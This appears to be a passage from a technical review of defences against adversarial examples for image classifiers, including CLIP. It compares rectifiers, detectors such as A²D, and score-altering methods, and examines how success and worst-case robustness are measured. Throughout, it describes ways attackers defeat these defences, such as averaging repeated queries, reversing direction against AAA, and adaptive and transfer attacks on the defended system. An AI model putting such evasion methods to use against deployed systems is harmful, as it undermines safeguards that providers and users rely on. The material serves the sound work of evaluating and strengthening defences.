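Su and Balogh's ATAC corrects the image's embedding and leaves the image itself unchanged. It measures how the embedding shifts when the image is flipped or slightly rotated. If the shifts agree in direction, it uses their average to correct the embedding. Average accuracy on 13 datasets was 80.9% under a 10-step PGD attack, compared with 60.2% on clean images. On Country211, a dataset of photographs classified by country, it was 65.6% on attacked images and only 16.5% on clean ones.

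A defence can't normally do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Su and Balogh explain that untargeted PGD uses the correct label to choose a perturbation that points away from the correct class. A defence that reverses this direction can find the correct label even for images that CLIP would have misclassified without an attack. Part of the 80.9% therefore comes from information the attack added.

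Examples from attacks that add less of this information were harder to correct. On six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 81% against ordinary PGD, but 54% when the attack stopped at the first wrong label and 35% when it aimed for a chosen label. Adaptive attacks lowered it to 7%. The early-stopping result is the most relevant to query attacks, because many of them also stop as soon as the label is wrong. The counterattack's noise test may have a similar weakness. Xing and colleagues observed false stability in PGD examples, and examples perturbed less far may not show it.

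### Altering the returned scores

The anti-adversary layer hides the slope of the scores by moving the input. A provider can achieve much the same by changing the scores directly, after the classifier has chosen its label. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the raw scores by a random positive number m, drawn anew for each query:

z'_k = m·z_k.

The method keeps the labels in the same order, so it never changes the predicted label and cannot correct a wrong one. But it makes successive scores hard to compare. Suppose the correct label leads the only other label by 0.5 in raw score, and a trial change reduces this lead to 0.4. If m is 1 for the first query and 3 for the second, the attacker sees the correct label's score rise from 0.62 to 0.77 and discards a useful change.

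On a CIFAR-10 network, drawing m between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 100% to 43% and that of NES from 99% to 73%. On an ImageNet network, Square Attack still succeeded on 49% of the images. Its successful runs took only 14 queries on average, so misleading scores had almost no chance to interfere.

An attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, ten repetitions raised the success rate of Square Attack from 36% to 43%, and from 40% to 55% when m varied only between 0.5 and 10. A wider range for m makes averaging less effective but also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. Random scaling increased the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7 to between 4.0 and 4.5 percentage points.

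An earlier defence, AAA, alters the scores without randomness. One version makes the attacker's loss rise and fall in waves, so an attack trying to lower the loss gets stuck in a dip. The random scaling paper describes an attack that gets past this by reversing direction whenever it has made no progress for several rounds. It succeeded against AAA 81% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary Square Attack, but successful runs needed an average of about 2,900 queries instead of 115.

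All of these score defences act while the attacker is still searching. They have no effect on label-only attacks, as *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges, or on examples made with another model. To tell whether a defence also restores correct labels, a tester can make adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and submit them to the defended system. Random scaling and the anti-adversary layer leave the wrong labels unchanged, while the CLIP counterattack corrects some of them.

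A provider could combine the two kinds of defence. Random scaling changes only what customers see, so a rectifier inside the system could still use the true scores and gradients.

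## How success is measured, and what worst case means

Every rectification success rate depends on which inputs the experimenters count. Morimoto and colleagues counted an image only if the undefended classifier labelled the original correctly and the attack then changed that label. This isolates the rectifier's contribution. A defended system in use also receives clean inputs, inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and altered inputs from failed attacks.

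### What the success rate leaves out

Suppose the bare classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. An attack changes the label of 600 of these, and the rectifier restores 91% of them, or 546. The attack fails on the other 300, which keep their correct label if the detector lets them through. That makes 846 correct labels, an accuracy of 84.6%. If the attack had fooled the classifier on all 900 photographs, the same 91% restoration rate would have given 819 correct labels. If it had fooled the classifier on only 100, the total would have been 891. The 100 photographs that the classifier got wrong from the start count as errors each time, because a rectifier is designed to restore the label from before the attack.

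Failed attacks can also lower accuracy. They leave altered images that still have the correct label, but many of these lie closer to the decision boundary than their originals, so a detector is more likely to flag them. Re-attacking a flagged image then gives it a wrong label. Hedge Defense carries the same risk. If the detector in the example flagged 100 of the 300 photographs on which the attack had failed, accuracy would drop from 84.6% to 74.6%, while the rectification success rate would stay at 91%.

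### Reading a worst case from a table

"Worst case" can mean the lowest success rate in a table, the share of inputs that a rectifier restores under every attack in the table, or the accuracy that remains when an attacker queries the defended system. Morimoto and colleagues use the first sense when they report worst-case success rates of "around 91%", which are for LocalSearch examples on CIFAR-10.

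An attacker who can try several attacks on each image may do better than the lowest restoration rate for a single attack suggests. The table doesn't give the share of images that the rectifier restores under every attack, but it sets limits on that share. With FGSM as the re-attack on CIFAR-10, the failure rates were 8.9% for LocalSearch, 0.8% for FGSM, 0.6% for JSMA and zero for the other four attacks. The share would be 91.1% if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 89.7% if no image failed under more than one attack, since the failures would then add up to 10.3%.

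This calculation assumes that all seven attacks used the same images. Morimoto and colleagues don't say whether the attacks did, and they may well have succeeded on different images.

The two limits are close because LocalSearch caused most of the failures. They are further apart for an attacker who can choose among target labels. For HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, FGSM re-attacks restored 99.7%, 93.9%, 90.6% and 86.3% of the examples aimed at the second- to fifth-ranked labels. On the same assumption, the rectifier would restore between 70.5% and 86.3% of images if the attacker could make all four examples for each image and keep one that the rectifier failed to restore. HopSkipJump needs only the classifier's labels, so this range is a better guide to query attacks than 91%.

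A worst case also needs a limit on perturbation size. One-step FGSM attacks aimed at the fifth-ranked label would lower the upper limit on CIFAR-10 to 12.2%, but only with perturbations about eight times as large as those of untargeted FGSM. The definition of robust accuracy includes such a limit, but the success rates come from attacks with no common limit.

These figures are all for attacks on the undefended classifier. When an attacker queries the defended system instead, the detector matters as much as the rectifier.

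### Detecting an example by the cost of attacking it

Morimoto and colleagues tested one complete system, in which their rectifier follows a detector called A²D (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, *Attack as Defense*, 2021). Like a re-attack, A²D exploits the fact that most adversarial examples, unlike most clean inputs, lie close to a decision boundary.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation that would change each image's label. On MNIST, the average was 3.56 for clean images, 0.11 for FGSM examples and 0.0004 for Carlini–Wagner examples. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.39 for clean images, 0.27 for FGSM examples and 0.0005 for Carlini–Wagner examples, so the FGSM examples were almost as hard to relabel as clean images.

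These estimates took minutes per image, so A²D counts the steps of an ordinary attack instead:

1. Attack 1,000 clean images with an iterative method such as BIM, and count the steps until each label changes. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the counts.
2. Attack the incoming input in the same way, and call its count n.
3. Compute z = (n − μ)/σ.
4. Flag the input as adversarial if z is below −1.28.

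If the counts follow a normal distribution, 10% of clean inputs fall below this threshold. For example, with a mean of 60 steps and a standard deviation of 20, the detector flags any input that changes its label in fewer than about 34 steps. This includes an input that takes 14 steps, which has a z of −2.3.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the BIM version called the model an average of 14 times for adversarial images and 65 times for clean ones. On ImageNet the averages were 1 and 4, which leaves little room to place a threshold. The Boundary Attack version needs no gradient, but it called the model 252 and 744 times on CIFAR-10.

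Clean inputs thus take the most computation to process, so running a re-attack after A²D no longer spares them nearly all of the extra computation. However, the detector's attack stops when the label changes, so it has already found the label that a re-attack with the same method and settings would return.

### The cost to clean inputs

Morimoto and colleagues tested the complete system on examples from four white-box attacks: FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner. They used different classifiers from those in their main experiment. The table gives their results in per cent, averaged over the four attacks, with FGSM as the re-attack. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the share of inputs that must be adversarial for the defended system to break even with the undefended classifier. Above that share, the defended system makes fewer errors.

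| Dataset | Attack in the detector | Adversarial inputs detected | Adversarial inputs correct | Clean inputs correct | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 99.9 | 97.8 | 86.2 | 12.4 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 99.9 | 97.8 | 88.1 | 10.8 |
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 95.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 94.0 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 95.3 | 89.9 | 85.7 | 13.7 |
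| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 77.5 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet | BIM | 99.3 | 98.0 | 87.6 | 11.2 |
| ImageNet | JSMA | 99.0 | 97.7 | 86.5 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 96.8 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 10.7 |

With the BIM detector on CIFAR-10, 13.4% of clean images got a wrong label because the detector flagged them and the re-attack changed their label.

To find the break-even point, let p be the share of inputs that are adversarial, and assume that the bare classifier gets every clean input right and every adversarial input wrong. The bare classifier is then right on a share 1 − p of all inputs. The defended system is right on

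0.887p + 0.866(1 − p).

This is larger than 1 − p when 0.887p exceeds 0.134(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 0.134/1.021, or about 13%.

Few services are likely to receive that many adversarial inputs. If 1% of inputs are adversarial, the bare classifier is right 99% of the time and the defended system 86.6%. For the defended system to be right more often at that level, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of clean inputs while still catching as many adversarial ones as it does now.

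Some errors do more harm than others, which could justify the defence even when a smaller share of inputs is adversarial. If 1% of inputs are adversarial, the system is worth using when a wrong label caused by an attack does at least 15 times as much harm as a wrong label on a clean input. That may be true when an attacker picks the moment and the target, but the system could also cause serious harm by mislabelling a clean image of a stop sign.

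Results on adversarial inputs alone can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack detector missed almost a quarter of the adversarial examples, far more than the other two detectors, but it has the lowest break-even share because it flagged only 3.6% of clean images.

Averages over the four attacks also obscure a weaker result on FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the BIM detector caught 81.2% of FGSM examples, and 63.2% of all FGSM examples ended up with the correct label. The re-attack therefore restored the correct label to about 78% of the detected examples, compared with 99.2% in the main experiment. The classifiers and attack settings differed between the two experiments, so a success rate near 100% may not carry over to another network.

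With the Boundary Attack detector, 41.6% of FGSM examples ended up with the correct label, the lowest rate for any combination. If "worst case" means the lowest rate in the table, the worst case for the complete system is about 42%.

The experiment included no query attacks. HopSkipJump examples should be easy for A²D to detect because they lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. Examples from attacks that stop at a size limit could be harder to detect, since some of them lie well past the boundary.

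### When the attacker queries the defended system

The examples in these experiments came from attacks on the bare classifier. The linear classifier from earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, shows why such examples don't test an attacker who queries the defended system. The origin has label B and lies 1 unit from the boundary. Suppose the detector flags every point within 0.2 units of the boundary, and the rectifier then swaps its label. As an input moves from the origin straight towards the boundary and past it, the defended system answers as follows:

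- Up to 0.8 units, the detector accepts the input, and the answer is B, which is correct.
- From 0.8 to 1 unit, the classifier still gives B, but the detector flags the input and the rectifier returns A.
- From 1 to 1.2 units, the classifier gives A, and the rectifier restores B.
- Beyond 1.2 units, the detector accepts the input again, and the answer is A.

An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation against the bare classifier stops just past 1 unit, where the rectifier always succeeds, so a test on such examples would give a success rate of 100%. But the defended system first gives a wrong answer after 0.8 units, so in the worst case it is less robust than the bare classifier.

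Real networks have more labels, and A²D counts steps instead of measuring distances, so the example shows only what can happen. But the system does return a wrong label for the clean images that A²D flagged, without any perturbation. With the BIM detector on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy can't exceed 86.6%, whatever the limit on perturbation size.

An attacker who queries the system sees only its final answers. When the rectifier restores the correct label, the attack counts that query as a failure and keeps searching. HopSkipJump searched this way against region-based classification and changed most of its votes. Morimoto and colleagues report no attack on the defended system, so their figures apply to attackers who don't respond to the defence.

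Croce and colleagues' re-test of AID-purifier shows how much measured robustness depends on which system is attacked. AID-purifier adjusts every input until a trained network scores it as less likely to be adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 49.3% without the defence. The defended system reached 56.0% on examples made by attacking the classifier alone, but only 43.8% when attacked directly, which is worse than having no defence. On the house numbers in SVHN, the corresponding figures were 10.5%, 62.0% and 29.1%, so the defence helped, but much less than the first test suggested.

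The study tested nine defences that adapt to each input, including AID-purifier. All nine did worse than their developers had reported, and the accuracy of one fell from 65.1% to 12.6%. Four left the classifier less robust than it was without them. The others improved robustness slightly but required a lot of computation, apart from one purifier that raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, still well below what adversarial training achieves. The defences made classification between 2 and 518 times slower. Croce and colleagues still consider this kind of defence promising, but none of the nine significantly improved on the best classifiers that don't adapt.

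### Adaptive tests of the detector

Zhao and colleagues considered attackers who know about A²D. They judged a direct attack on the step count infeasible because the count has no gradient and each trial would require running another attack. They tested an attack that gives the wrong label a larger lead, which moves examples further past the boundary. On MNIST, A²D alone detected every example except at the largest lead, where it missed about 3%. On CIFAR-10, they tested A²D only together with adversarial training. With an L2 limit of 1.6, the attack succeeded on at most 3% of images.

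These results cover only the detector without a rectifier, and only one of the many attacks an informed attacker could try. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give good reason for caution in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the developers had already run adaptive tests on almost all of them.

Like A²D, one of the thirteen was a detector that counts the steps an attack needs, but it treats a high count as suspicious and also checks the effect of random noise. Its step count had no simple gradient either, so the lack of a simple gradient in A²D is weak evidence that A²D is secure.

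In 2017, hardly any developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that nearly all did by 2020, but often by reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences they studied, so a standard collection of attacks can't replace an attack designed for the particular system.

Tramèr and colleagues also observe that most standard attacks produce examples that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. A detector can learn to recognize these traits without being able to recognize adversarial examples in general.

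### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

The failure of detectors was not new in 2020. Carlini and Wagner had examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found the task much harder than researchers had believed. Tramèr later gave a general reason. One half of the argument is the construction that turns a detector robust at distance ε into a rectifier that works up to ε/2. The other half goes in the opposite direction, from a classifier robust at ε/2 to a detector robust at ε:

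1. Classify the incoming input.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of it for a point with a different label.
3. If there is one, reject the input. Otherwise return the label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε and the detector accepts the result. The midpoint between the original and the altered input is within ε/2 of both. It has the same label as the altered input, because the search found no other label nearby. It also has the correct label, because the classifier is robust within ε/2 of the original. The detector therefore returns the correct label.

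A²D is a rough version of this procedure, since it rejects inputs for which a short attack finds another label. The guarantee requires a classifier that is already robust, so it does not apply to A²D on an ordinary network. The procedure also accepts a clean input only if every point within ε/2 of it gets the same label, so its accuracy on clean inputs is no better than the classifier's robust accuracy.

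The two constructions show that detection and classification are equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the computation for the searches. One objection is that these searches are intractable, so a detector might be practical even though the classifier it implies is not. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make classifiers more robust. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data, and the constructions need no additional data. Tramèr is arguing from current evidence and doesn't claim to have ruled out the objection.

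To apply this result to published detectors, Tramèr first works out what robust accuracy each one claims. It is at least

1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate) − (error rate on clean inputs).

One CIFAR-10 detector claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% for L2 perturbations of up to 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, detectors did about as well as classifiers did at half the distance. The best guaranteed detector reached 37% at an L∞ distance of 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

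The same check casts some doubt on the CIFAR-10 result for A²D with adversarial training. If the detector flags 10% of clean images and misses 3% of attacks at an L2 distance of 1.6, the claimed robust accuracy is 87% minus the classifier's error rate on clean images. This would imply that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at a distance of 0.8. The best classifier that Tramèr lists for a similar distance, 0.85, had a robust accuracy of 66%. Unless A²D's classifier got about a fifth of clean images wrong, the claim exceeded the state of the art at the time, so a stronger attack probably exists.

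A detector followed by a rectifier always returns a label, so the complete system is a classifier. Any claim about its worst case is therefore a claim about robust classification at the full distance ε, without the factor of two. If the system's 88.7% on CIFAR-10 held against every attack within an L∞ limit of 4/255, it would have beaten the 79% that Tramèr gives as the best result without extra training data. But the 88.7% was measured on four fixed attacks with no common limit, so it doesn't establish worst-case accuracy, and Morimoto and colleagues don't claim that it does.

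### Tests with black-box attackers

Many of these tests give the attacker full access to the model, which may be too strict a standard for a service that reveals only its answers. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine recent defences against weaker attackers. Its adaptive attack is a transfer attack. The attacker has some or all of the training images and trains a substitute model on the labels the defended system gives those images.

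Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy under this attack by less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10, compared with no defence. Seven also gained less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, but they were not the same seven. Only Buffer Zones, which combines a vote among several networks with a detector, gained more than 25 points on both datasets. It raised accuracy by as much as 66.7 points on CIFAR-10, but its strongest version lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points.

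The other exception on CIFAR-10 was Roth and colleagues' test of how noise shifts the scores. It raised accuracy by 31.9 points against one of the attacks, even though white-box attacks had defeated it. So a defence that fails in the white-box worst case can still hinder a weaker attacker. However, the test's average gain on Fashion-MNIST was only 2.3 points.

Mahmood and colleagues suggest that detectors help because they withhold labels, so the attacker can't train the substitute model on inputs that the system rejects. A rectifier may lose this advantage because it returns a label for every input.

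This attack adapts the substitute model to the defence, but it doesn't use further queries to improve each example. Mahmood and colleagues left out score-based and decision-based attacks because they held that even slight randomness defeats them. HopSkipJump's success against region-based classification suggests otherwise. In any case, a system that uses BIM to detect and FGSM to rectify has no randomness, so its answers give a query attacker consistent information.

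The advice that Croce and colleagues draw from their re-tests covers these gaps. Applied to a detector and rectifier, it amounts to the following tests:

1. Make altered inputs on the bare classifier and submit them to the defended system, including those that failed to change the label.
2. Run score-based and label-only query attacks on the defended system, and compare the results with the same attacks on the bare classifier.
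3. Attack the whole system with gradients, using approximations where a component has none.
4. If the system's answers are random, average them over several runs or fix the randomness during the attack.
5. Design an attack for this particular defence, and check that it does better than the general ones.

Morimoto and colleagues carried out part of the first test, using only successful examples. The second test matters most for query attacks and needs no access to the system's internals.

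Evaluation practice still varied in 2026. *Beyond False Stability* did not include an adaptive attack, but Lee and colleagues did when they tested a detector that looks for attacks in a service's stream of queries. The detector caught every query sequence containing an attack in their main tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

A detector of this kind can interrupt an attack before it produces an adversarial example to rectify. Its false alarms still matter, because at a 6% false alarm rate they would outnumber real attacks if fewer than about 1 in 18 sequences contained an attack.
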